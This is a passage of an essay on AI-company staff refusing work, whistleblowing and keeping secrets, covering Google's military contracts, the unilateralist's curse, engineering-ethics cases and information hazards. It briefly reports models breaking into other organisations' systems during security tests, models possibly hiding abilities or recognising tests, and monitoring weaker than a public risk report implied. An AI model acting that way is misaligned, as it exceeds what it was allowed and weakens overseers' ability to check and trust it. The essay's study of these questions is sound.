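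Google withdrew the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and a colleague published new principles without the promises on weapons and surveillance. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

The 2018 protests kept Google out of some military work for several years, but they did not stop the military from getting the work done. How much that matters depends on why an employee refuses. A Google engineer who wanted to avoid complicity in drone strikes succeeded, at least until Google changed its policy. If her aim was to prevent harm, she achieved little unless the delay or the public debate protected someone.

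### Sit-ins, dismissals and a partial success

In 2021, while Google's weapons pledge was still in force, Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Some employees feared that the services would help Israel's military harm Palestinians, and in April 2024 a group occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and California. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed about 50 employees, some of whom said they had not taken part, and kept the contract.

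Google had negotiated with the Maven protesters, or at least answered them, but it treated the Nimbus sit-ins as misconduct. The sit-ins were more disruptive than the Maven protests, and the Nimbus contract was worth over a hundred times as much. There were also far fewer Nimbus protesters, which made them easier to dismiss.

Protesters at Microsoft achieved slightly more. In August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Current and former employees, who had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for over a year, occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four employees after that month's protests. But in September it cut off the unit's access to some services, and Smith credited The Guardian's reporting.

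The reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company. The protesters had kept up the pressure, but Microsoft seems to have acted because of a specific fact that it could check and found hard to defend. In this case, refusal and whistleblowing probably worked better together than either would have alone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

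Employees at other companies asked their own leaders to take the same position. In a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). More than 200 had signed by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026). Unions and other groups representing workers at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft sent a similar appeal (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026)).

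OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its hardware and robotics work, resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to separate the staff's influence from the customers'.

Google conceded less to its staff. In late April, more than 600 employees publicly asked Pichai to reject a classified agreement, and the company signed it hours later, according to *Incredibly Ashamed* (IBTimes UK). The agreement says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan (2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. A lawyer at LawAI added that Google must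 remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had tried to prevent this from inside the company. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a post on his blog, turntrout, he writes that more than 250 colleagues signed his petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to fight for limits. Turner also drafted a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, but Turner says they never got back to him. He left the company in June.

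Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign, since losing him would have been a disaster for Google. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he backed Anthropic in a court filing. Because the contract contains no binding limits, Turner guesses that Dean never made the threat. That is weak evidence, since Google could have ignored a threat. Dean had left the company by early August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the contract. Turner has better support for his conclusion that the public cannot rely on insiders to stand by their principles and needs binding contracts, independent auditors and legislation.

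Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement. She used sick leave and holiday, then resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had recently resigned or were about to (Slashdot, 2026, *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military*).

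### Why most staff have less leverage than in 2018

Protesters now make up a much smaller share of Google's workforce. In spring 2018, 4,000 signatures represented nearly 5 percent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The letter against the classified agreement eventually drew about 1,000 signatures, or roughly half a percent of the approximately 190,000 employees Alphabet had by 2026. By contrast, 4,500 Google workers signed a petition for protection from layoffs in July 2026 (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026)). People who fear for their jobs are presumably less willing to risk them over a contract.

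Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened tech workers. She also said Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. Staff had used a mailing list to spread the news about Maven. In 2026 one DeepMind researcher said many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement because Google had never clearly told them.

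A company also loses more now by refusing the Pentagon. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract and the hope of larger ones. In 2026 its executives could see what had happened to Anthropic. They also knew that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon would have lost very little if Google had refused.

The technology has also become more general. In 2018 an engineer could refuse to work on Maven and keep improving Google Maps. Now an engineer who improves Gemini, Google's main AI model, also improves it for the Pentagon. Liguori had joined DeepMind to help route power through electricity grids more efficiently. Employees like her can't avoid military work by declining one assignment, because the same model serves every customer. They have to refuse most of the job, resign, or persuade the company to restrict how customers use the model.

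DeepMind's researchers are in a stronger position than most tech workers because they are scarce and the company worries about losing them, according to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026). On 12 November two unions asked a UK government body to confirm that they had enough support among DeepMind staff to hold a ballot on recognition. About 1,000 people would qualify for membership, according to WIRED, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google said it had acted in good faith and respected employees' right to choose. It has let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after the law gave unions a right of access (Stan, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

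The organisers want a contractual right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let militaries automate killing. An employee who objects alone could then decline the work without her job depending on how many colleagues joined her. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's legal position is that the union could negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes. If DeepMind is right, the union could still organise people who want to refuse, but it could not force the company to bargain over the projects they refuse.

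When Steinhorn wrote on 1 December, staff expected a vote soon. After Liguori published her employment contract, which banned her from disparaging DeepMind for life, the company had begun looking at changing that clause. This was the only concession staff could point to by then. The company has not changed the Pentagon agreement.

### Should engineers overrule an elected government?

Many people find these protests undemocratic because they think a few thousand well-paid, unelected engineers should not be able to block an elected government's defence policy. Altman seems to have had a similar objection in mind in March 2026, when he criticised companies that abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Google's position that democracies should lead in AI supports the same conclusion, since a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help its army may lose to a dictatorship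 that gives its engineers no choice.

The usual reply is that refusing to help with a policy does not block it. The Pentagon replaced Google and expanded Maven. Outside wartime conscription, democracies don't normally make people work on weapons, and a citizen who turns down a job at an arms manufacturer has not overruled anyone. Peter Asaro, who supported the Maven protesters in 2018, also questioned whether a global company with intimate access to the lives of billions of people should strengthen one country's military. Many of the people whose work the Pentagon now uses cannot vote in American elections. Liguori, for example, is an Italian who was working in London.

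The reply is convincing for an individual who declines an assignment, but less so for the Maven letter, whose signers wanted Google never to build warfare technology, even if other employees were happy to do the work. Still, a company may choose its customers, and its staff may try to influence that choice, as its shareholders do. The objection would be much stronger if only two or three companies could supply something a country needed to defend itself, and staff at all of them refused. Their refusal would then amount to a veto, and they would owe the public a much better justification than personal discomfort.

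Voters also need to know what their government is doing. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon exempted Maven from freedom of information requests soon after the 2018 controversy. The employees' protest helped democratic control more than it hindered it, because it gave the public one of its few early chances to debate the programme.

### Refusing a training run or a release

No well-known case exists of staff at a frontier AI company jointly refusing to carry out a training run or a release on safety grounds. Individuals may have refused privately, since a researcher who asks to change teams rarely makes the news. The nearest public examples are the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's executives decided on themselves, and the July 2026 letter, which was an appeal rather than a refusal to work.

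The democratic objection is weaker here than for Maven, because a team that refuses to train a model is defying its executives rather than the voters. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, but no elected government has ordered a company to train a particular model.

Maven is only a partial guide to whether employees could stop a frontier AI model by refusing to work on it. Google could drop Maven and lose little, whereas a frontier AI company that cancels its next model gives up its main product, so executives would resist much harder. But fewer people can manage a large training run than can write ordinary software, and a delay of even a few weeks hurts a company that is racing its rivals. Thirty pretraining specialists who refused to work could probably exert more pressure than a petition signed by a thousand employees from across the company, though a rival might take the lead while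 they held out.

Employees who refuse work are more likely to succeed if they ask for something small and specific. Suppose the company in the skipped-test example is about to release another model without the biological weapons test, and only the engineer and two colleagues can write the release report. If she refuses alone, the other two can write it, and she risks her job and her visa. If all three refuse until someone runs the test, the company can either fire them and delay the launch while it trains replacements, or spend nine days running the test.

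## How sure an employee must be before going public

An employee who refuses an assignment and turns out to be wrong has usually wasted some of her company's time, but if she goes public and is wrong, she may frighten people for nothing, harm innocent colleagues and make the next warning harder to believe. De George therefore thought she had no duty to go public without documents that would convince an impartial observer. Many people would accept much weaker evidence if the danger were grave enough. For example, someone who smells gas in a block of flats warns the neighbours without waiting for an engineer to find the leak.

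How sure an employee must be before going public depends on how much harm a false warning would do and how much harm would follow from wrongly staying silent. A false alarm about a gas leak takes up ten minutes of the neighbours' time, while a false claim that a company's product can kill people does far more harm.

### How the threshold moves

Suppose a true warning would do an amount of good *B*, and a false alarm would do an amount of harm *C*. If *p* is the chance that the employee is right, a warning does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

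*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Some invented figures show how the threshold changes. They assume that a false alarm does no harm if someone corrects it quickly.

| Good done by a true warning | Harm done by a false alarm | Chance of a quick correction | How sure she must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | None | 10% |
| 99 | 1 | None | 1% |
| 9 | 5 | None | 36% |
| 9 | 5 | 80% | 10% |

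An employee can be less sure before going public when the danger is more serious, but she must be surer if a false alarm would do more harm. She can also be less sure if others are likely to check her claim. Checking makes a true warning more useful too, because people are more willing to act on a claim that someone else has confirmed. But if outsiders would soon find the problem anyway, her warning adds little, so she needs to be surer.

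If every employee who was only 1 percent sure of a disaster went public, about 99 in 100 of those warnings would be false alarms, and people would stop listening. Each false alarm would then do more harm than the table assumes. So a tiny chance of extinction can't justify announcing that a disaster is coming. An employee can still say that she puts the chance at 1 percent and explain why, since that wouldn't be a false alarm if nothing happened.

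De George meant his standard only as a test of whether an employee has a duty to warn the public. It is too strict as a test of whether a warning would do good, because it suits only cases where the harm from a false alarm far exceeds the benefit of a true warning.

### Five colleagues with the same evidence

Several people usually see the same evidence, and any one of them can call a journalist, so the most alarmed person can decide for all of them. Suppose five colleagues have read the same test results, and each thinks a warning is worthwhile if the model is at least 10 percent likely to be dangerous. They put the chance at 2, 4, 5, 8 and 20 percent. Only the fifth goes to the press, but the warning becomes public even though their average estimate is just under 8 percent.

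Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if everyone cares only about the common good. In their model, each person estimates the value of an act with some random error. Suppose a warning would do one unit of net harm and the errors have a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking that the warning would do good, and the chance that at least one of five makes this mistake is

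1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 0.58.

Auctions have the same problem. The winner may have paid too much, because the other bidders all thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

The best remedy is for colleagues to compare judgements before anyone acts. The employee at 20 percent may have seen a message that the others missed, in which case the others should be more worried, or she may have misread a chart. Bostrom and colleagues accept that talking doesn't always produce agreement and that people in this position can't always identify one another.

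If the fifth colleague can't ask the others, she can treat their silence as evidence that she is too alarmed. In the model, if everyone follows the same policy, each person in a group of two should act only when acting seems at least 0.54 units better than doing nothing. In a group of four, the threshold rises to one unit.

Colleagues' silence is stronger evidence that a model is safe when they feel free to speak. Suppose one of five colleagues thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and the other four say nothing. If each of the four would speak up half the time about a dangerous model and 2 percent of the time about a safe one, their silence should cut the fifth colleague's estimate to under 2 percent. But if they feared dismissal and would each speak up only 10 percent of the time about a dangerous model, the same silence should cut the estimate only to 15 percent.

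Colleagues can also agree to follow a shared rule, such as a majority vote, whatever each of them privately believes. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought". With the same errors as before, a majority of five would back the harmful warning only 3 percent of the time. Requiring everyone to agree would be a mistake, because the least worried person would decide. If the warning would do one unit of good, requiring unanimity would block it 58 percent of the time.

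In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They met at Asilomar the next February and settled on guidelines. A vote works less well if all the voters make the same mistake, which is a real possibility among people who share an employer and assumptions.

Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost such a vote among officials with his security clearance, since most of them presumably thought the papers should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own proposal. They answer that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released, though Ellsberg would have had to guess how they would vote on documents they had never seen. They also suspect that people are more likely to remember unilateral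 acts that turned out well.

Proponents of deferring to the group concede that it does harm where people already hesitate too much to act alone. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform about as much as they should. Another, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, observes that people bring up the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting, and a manager could easily do this to keep an employee from going public.

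AI employees who speak out can lose their jobs and their shares, so most of them already have strong reasons to keep quiet. For most disclosures, the unilateralist's curse is probably a smaller problem than this silence. The curse is a much larger problem for information hazards, such as a method of defeating a model's safeguards, because one anonymous post can release the method and nobody can take it back.

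### Five colleagues who each wait

All five may also stay silent because each hopes that another will speak. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose everyone wants somebody to give the warning, but whoever gives it suffers a personal loss equal to 30 percent of what she thinks the warning is worth. A sole witness will speak. With *n* witnesses, waiting backfires only if all the others wait too. If each stays silent with probability *q*, speaking and waiting are equally attractive when

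*q*^(*n* − 1) = 0.3.

If each witness is counting on the others to speak, the chance that nobody does can rise from 9 percent with two witnesses to 22 percent with five. Extra witnesses make a warning more likely if each decides independently.

Treating colleagues' silence as evidence of safety makes this error worse. Five colleagues who each put the chance of danger at 12 percent may all be reassured by the others' silence, lower their estimates below their 10 percent threshold for speaking up, and say nothing. Comparing judgements helps with both errors because it can restrain one person who is too alarmed or reveal that everyone is worried. If everyone is, they can agree on who will speak, or speak together.

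### Facts, broken promises and opinions

An employee who reveals a hidden fact, such as an ignored security warning, should have seen it herself or have a document that shows it. Readers will take the fact as established, and the people she names may suffer for it. She doesn't have to prove that the fact will lead to a catastrophe.

To show that a company broke a public commitment, an employee needs its exact words and evidence that the company did something else. She doesn't need to show that anyone was in danger, only that people relied on something untrue. Sometimes outsiders can make the whole case. After Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the forum post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* complained that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a critic objected to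 Anthropic dropping its pledge to slow or stop development, and that Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Both versions of the policy are public, so an insider could add little except what executives said privately about the change. Insiders matter much more when a company still claims to keep a promise it has broken.

No document can prove an opinion about overall risk, such as Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. If such opinions required proof, nobody could say that the risk was low either. An employee who gives such an opinion should tell her listeners honestly how confident she is, what she bases the opinion on and how much of the company she knows.

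In the skipped-test example, the engineer can reveal that the log has a gap, which is a fact, and that a commitment was probably broken. Readers will conclude that nobody ran the test, so she should add that another team may have run it.

Suppose she is 80 percent sure that nobody ran the test. If a true report would do nine units of good and a false one five units of harm, she needs to be at least 36 percent sure to tell a newspaper. She needs to be only 10 percent sure to tell a regulator who has an 80 percent chance of correcting a false report before it does harm. She clears both thresholds, but they only compare reporting with staying silent, and she can still go to the board first.

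Perhaps only the employee, the release manager and one colleague know about the gap, so the danger that one overly alarmed person acts alone is fairly small, and smaller than the danger that each waits for the others to act. The employee can infer almost nothing from the release manager's silence, because the release manager wrote that the test could wait. If she trusts the other colleague, she should ask what he thinks.

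### What METR could and could not establish

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It argued that the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. It also acknowledged that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believed.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR, the independent evaluator that Benton joined. The review relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

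The best guess of METR's reviewers was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Its conclusion could still be true even though its argument was weak. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, and without METR only an insider could have corrected that impression.

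METR then got much more access to study how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions left the public with METR's conclusions and few of the reasons for them.

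Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet doubled the pace of its research. In the private version, its central estimate was a speed-up factor just below two, and it thought this more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. The public wording wasn't false, but it sounded more certain than the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but suggested that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

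Insiders' testimony matters in a case like this because outsiders can't see the evidence. An employee who had read both versions could say that the public one was more reassuring, and METR or a regulator with access could confirm it. But even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. If an employee says that hidden evidence proves a catastrophe is near, the public should ask whether other people who have seen it agree.

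Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review a draft report, as an insider might. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The model took 24 minutes and began by acknowledging its conflict of interest. This check is useful but a poor substitute for an independent one, because the report was partly about whether people can trust such models.

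Insiders can miss facts too. In July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. An employee who had sincerely insisted in July that there were only three would have been wrong.

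Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise for anyone to cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluators too. If companies allowed this, the public would depend much less on what insiders are willing to say.

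### Alarmed and optimistic insiders

Safety teams attract people who already worry about AI, and the employees who speak publicly are probably more worried than their colleagues. If one employee in five puts the danger at 20 percent, a journalist is more likely to hear from that person than from the other four. This is a good reason not to treat public warnings as typical of staff opinion.

People who think AI companies' work is indefensible mostly don't apply, or they leave. Those who stay often own shares that will be worth more if the company moves fast. Cotra points out that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists too, but they stand to gain much less than employees do from going faster. These pressures make insiders too optimistic, and it is hard to say whether this bias is larger than the bias toward alarm that comes from who joins these companies. Anyone who discounts insiders'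 alarm because of that selection should also discount their reassurance.

An employee who gives up a fortune to warn the public is probably sincere but may still be mistaken. An anonymous survey of all technical staff would be better evidence of what insiders think than statements from a few volunteers, but it would still leave out people who refused to join the company. Insiders could also publish short-term predictions, such as whether a model will escape a test environment in the next six months, so that outsiders could later check whose judgement was good.

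Bias matters less when an employee reveals facts that others can check, though she has often promised to keep those secret.

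## Whether confidentiality can forbid a warning

An employee who has promised to keep her company's secrets needs a good reason to reveal them, even if no court would punish her. How good the reason must be depends on what the secret is, who would learn it and how the company got her to promise.

### The case for secrecy

Doctors, lawyers and priests have long kept secret what people confide in them. In *The Limits of Confidentiality* (1983), the philosopher Sissela Bok observed that accountants, bankers and social workers had come to claim a similar duty of confidentiality. Lee, in *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*, summarises Bok's reasons for respecting it: people need control over personal information, their relationships depend on being able to share secrets, someone who pledges silence gives up some of her freedom to speak, and professional secrecy is useful to society.

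The first two reasons concern private lives, which companies don't have, but the other two apply to AI employees. An engineer who signed a confidentiality agreement when she took the job got a good salary in return, and her employer told her things it would otherwise have kept from her. In *Can Lawyers Be Trusted?*, Bok lists breaking promises, along with violence and deceit, as things every society has to restrain.

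An employer also has a fair interest in keeping its inventions secret. If a company spends $100 million finding a better way to train models and an employee publishes it, rivals get the method for free. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast may not care if this discourages research, but the leak would also help rivals move faster.

The best argument for secrecy is that it lets safety staff see sensitive work. Suppose executives tell a safety team about 20 problems a year, and the team gets 15 fixed. After a leak, the executives mention only 12, and the team gets nine fixed. To be worthwhile, the leak has to do more good than the six fixes lost each year. Outside evaluators also depend on confidentiality. Anthropic showed METR evidence that it would not show the public, and it would presumably have shown METR less if it had expected the evidence to become public.

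Medicine has faced this question for much longer. *Health Law* (2003) gives what may be the most persuasive argument for breaking a patient's confidence, which is that preventing a serious injury to someone else matters more than the damage to the patient. The argument assumes that a report would help the person in danger. It also has to allow for future patients, who may tell their doctors less if they expect to be reported.

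This is a good reason not to leak every disagreement. It is a much weaker objection to an employee who would break her promise only if the company refused to deal with a grave danger, because executives who deal with such dangers have little to fear from her.

### Loyalty to the firm and to colleagues

Some employees would feel like traitors if they revealed a secret, even one they had never promised in writing to keep. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, the philosopher Ronald Duska thinks this feeling is a mistake, because a company is not the kind of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. In his view, the only real conflict is between what a whistleblower owes society and what she owes herself, since she may suffer for speaking. *Loyalty in business?* (2002) finds that his view rests on two premises, that loyalty belongs only in relationships that demand self-sacrifice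 with no expectation of reward, and that employment is not such a relationship.

The first premise is doubtful. Soldiers and nurses expect to be paid, yet many are loyal to their regiments and hospitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that people can become loyal to an organisation they chose to join, if it comes to matter to them for its own sake. That describes many AI employees, who joined because they believed in the company's mission. Even if Duska is right about companies, an employee can owe loyalty to her colleagues, who may have written candid messages they never expected strangers to read.

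Loyalty rarely requires silence about a grave danger. Larmer argues that whistleblowing is entirely compatible with loyalty to an employer. Someone who takes a drunk friend's car keys is not betraying him, and an engineer who tells the board about a skipped test may save the company from a disaster. The argument is less convincing when an employee goes to a newspaper and the story ruins the company. Still, Ewin points out in *Corporate Loyalty* that loyalty is not always a virtue and that managers should not seek whatever loyalty they can get. Loyalty gives an employee reason to try the board first and to leave out the names of junior colleagues, but not to leave the public in danger.

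### What a promise cannot cover

People who make an agreement can give up their own claims, but not anyone else's. If a landlord pays an electrician to keep quiet about wiring that could start a fire, the tenants still have a claim to know, because they never agreed to give it up. Likewise, an AI company and its engineer cannot give up the public's claim to a warning.

Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, takes an example from the television series *The Sopranos*. A gangster who promises to keep quiet about a murder his boss committed has no moral duty to keep that promise. Delmas concludes that the weight of a promise depends partly on its content. Most of an AI company's secrets, unlike the gangster's, are innocent, so an employee's promise to keep them is generally binding, but it has little force where it would hide a grave danger.

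Defenders of secrecy can answer that an employee who promises silence also promises not to keep weighing whether to break it, a kind of duty the philosopher Joseph Raz called exclusionary. This is sensible up to a point, because a promise means little if the employee reconsiders it whenever her manager annoys her. But a promise can exclude petty reasons for speaking, such as a grudge or a wish for attention, without excluding a threat to thousands of lives.

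Bok accepts that organisations need some secrecy to function. She objects when it protects violence, deceit or broken promises, and she puts the burden of proof on professionals who want exemptions from ordinary morality. She mainly criticised the 1980s version of an American rule for lawyers. It let a lawyer reveal a client's planned crime only if the crime was likely to cause "imminent death or substantial bodily harm", and even then it did not require her to. Bok pointed out that a lawyer might learn that a client was about to sell a dangerously defective car or drug. The sale might be legal, and the victims would be unknown people in the future. Fears about frontier AI also often involve legal conduct and unknown future victims, so a rule that allowed warnings only about imminent crimes would forbid most of the warnings that matter.

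A promise also binds less if it was made under pressure. An employee asked to sign on her first day can turn the job down, but the OpenAI staff who risked losing shares they had already earned had much less choice. A promise made under that kind of threat creates little duty to the company that made the threat. Revealing some of the secrets it covers may still be wrong, though, because a method for making a virus is just as dangerous if the promise was forced.

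### Two unsafe apartment buildings

In NSPE's *Duty To Report Safety Violations*, a client selling a 60-year-old apartment building hired an engineer to check its structure and required him to keep his report confidential. The client had already said that he would repair nothing before the sale. The structure was sound, but the client told the engineer that the electrical and mechanical systems broke safety codes. The engineer warned the client that the occupants could get hurt, mentioned the conversation briefly in his report, and told nobody else.

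The ethics board ruled that the engineer's silence was unethical and criticised him because he "went along". NSPE's rule on clients' business affairs has no exception for danger, but another rule lets engineers disclose confidential facts when the law or the code requires it. The board read the second rule together with the duty to hold public safety paramount, and decided that safety came first.

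A year later NSPE's board considered the case of an engineer hired by a lawyer who was defending a landlord against his tenants. The engineer found structural defects that he believed put the tenants in immediate danger. The tenants' lawsuit had not mentioned these defects, and the lawyer told the engineer to keep them secret because of the litigation. He obeyed, and the board ruled that he should have told both the tenants and the authorities directly.

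The board does uphold confidentiality when nobody is in danger. In an earlier case, it ruled against an engineer who inspected a house for a buyer and sent a copy of the report to the seller's estate agent. The report listed only minor repairs, but sharing it could have weakened the buyer's bargaining position.

Some engineers think a duty to report a client's wrongdoing to outsiders is too demanding. Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, described an invented case in which an engineer found that her client was breaking the law on waste disposal, told the client, and told no one else because of a confidentiality agreement. Hoke thought the engineer's silence probably violated the society's code if it furthered a public hazard. In a 2014 column, she reported objections from engineers, including Paul Cella, a fellow of the society, who replied that the engineer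 had done her duty when she told the client. He argued that her findings might be wrong, that the public had not hired her, and that the company was responsible for obeying the law.

Cella was right that the company bears the main responsibility. But once the engineer knows the company won't act, its responsibility doesn't protect the people living near the waste. Cella allowed that an engineer might feel compelled to break a confidence if a danger were "so serious, clear, and present" that she could not stay silent. He and NSPE's board therefore agree that a promise can't forbid every warning, but disagree about how bad and how certain the danger must be. Hoke's suggested tests for speaking out closely resemble De George's conditions on serious harm, evidence and internal channels.

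An engineer can sometimes give a warning without revealing any of the client's secrets. In the older case of the company that misled a public hearing about its waste discharge, the ethics board held that telling the authority about the danger would not disclose the client's "technical processes or business affairs", according to the text at the Online Ethics Center. The authority could learn what it needed to know about the water without learning how the factory made its products.

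### When the secret itself is dangerous

News of an AI model's dangerous capability might reach people who want to use it, whereas hardly anyone could use news of bad wiring to hurt the tenants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can cause harm, and several of them apply to AI employees.

Bostrom calls specific data that can be dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, a data hazard. He calls a general idea that can be dangerous without the details an idea hazard, because a capable person can work out the details, and learning that something is possible may encourage others to attempt it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public. People who want to do harm have many options, and they may learn from a warning which to try first.

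A single sentence can create a data hazard, an idea hazard and an attention hazard. Suppose an employee writes that a released model helped an untrained tester make a particular toxin, and explains how. The recipe is a data hazard. Even without the recipe, readers learn that an untrained person can do this, which is an idea hazard. If she says only that the model is good at biology, which its users may already know, she could still draw the attention of people who would misuse it, which is an attention hazard.

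Bostrom also counts a firm's loss of intellectual property to a competitor as an information hazard, but it mainly harms the firm. Companies have an incentive to describe commercial or embarrassing secrets as dangers to the public, and Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests. An employee can test a claim of public danger by asking who could do harm with the information, and how. If nobody can give her a plausible answer, secrecy probably protects the company's profits or reputation.

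Hiding information can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He adds that ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge, and that when knowing only part of the truth puts people in danger, the best response may be to tell them more.

### What an AI insider can reveal

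The table puts the secrets of a frontier AI company in rough order, from the most dangerous to release to the least.

| What she knows | What could happen if she published it | What she can usually say instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone with enough computers could run the model and strip out its safeguards | That the company protects the weights badly |
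| Dangerous biological or cyber findings | Attackers could copy them | That tests found a serious danger, and how the company responded |
| Security flaws that nobody has fixed | Thieves or hostile states could break in | That executives ignored a serious warning, without saying where the flaw is |
| Methods that make models more capable | Rivals could build stronger models sooner | That capabilities are growing faster than the company admits |
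| Skipped safety tests | Some attackers might take an interest in the model | Which promise the company broke, and when |
| Internal estimates of risk | The company might face embarrassment and public alarm | The estimate itself, and the main reasons for it |

An employee never needs to publish model weights or a recipe for a weapon to warn the public. Nobody can recall such material once it is public, and outsiders don't need to see it to understand that a company stores it carelessly.

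The cases in the middle of the table are harder. An employee who says that a new training method has doubled the speed of progress reveals no details, but rivals learn that such a method exists and may look for it. If the public already knows that progress is fast, rivals may learn more from her warning than the public does. The order of the cases in the table can also change. A flaw is much less dangerous to discuss after the company has fixed it, and a risk estimate is more dangerous to discuss if it specifies the kind of attack the country is least prepared for.

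Skipped tests and risk estimates are near the bottom because they mostly describe how the company behaves. An outsider can do little harm by knowing that executives put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, but voters and legislators could use that information. These are also the facts that a company has the strongest reasons to hide for its own sake.

### Least detail, safest recipient

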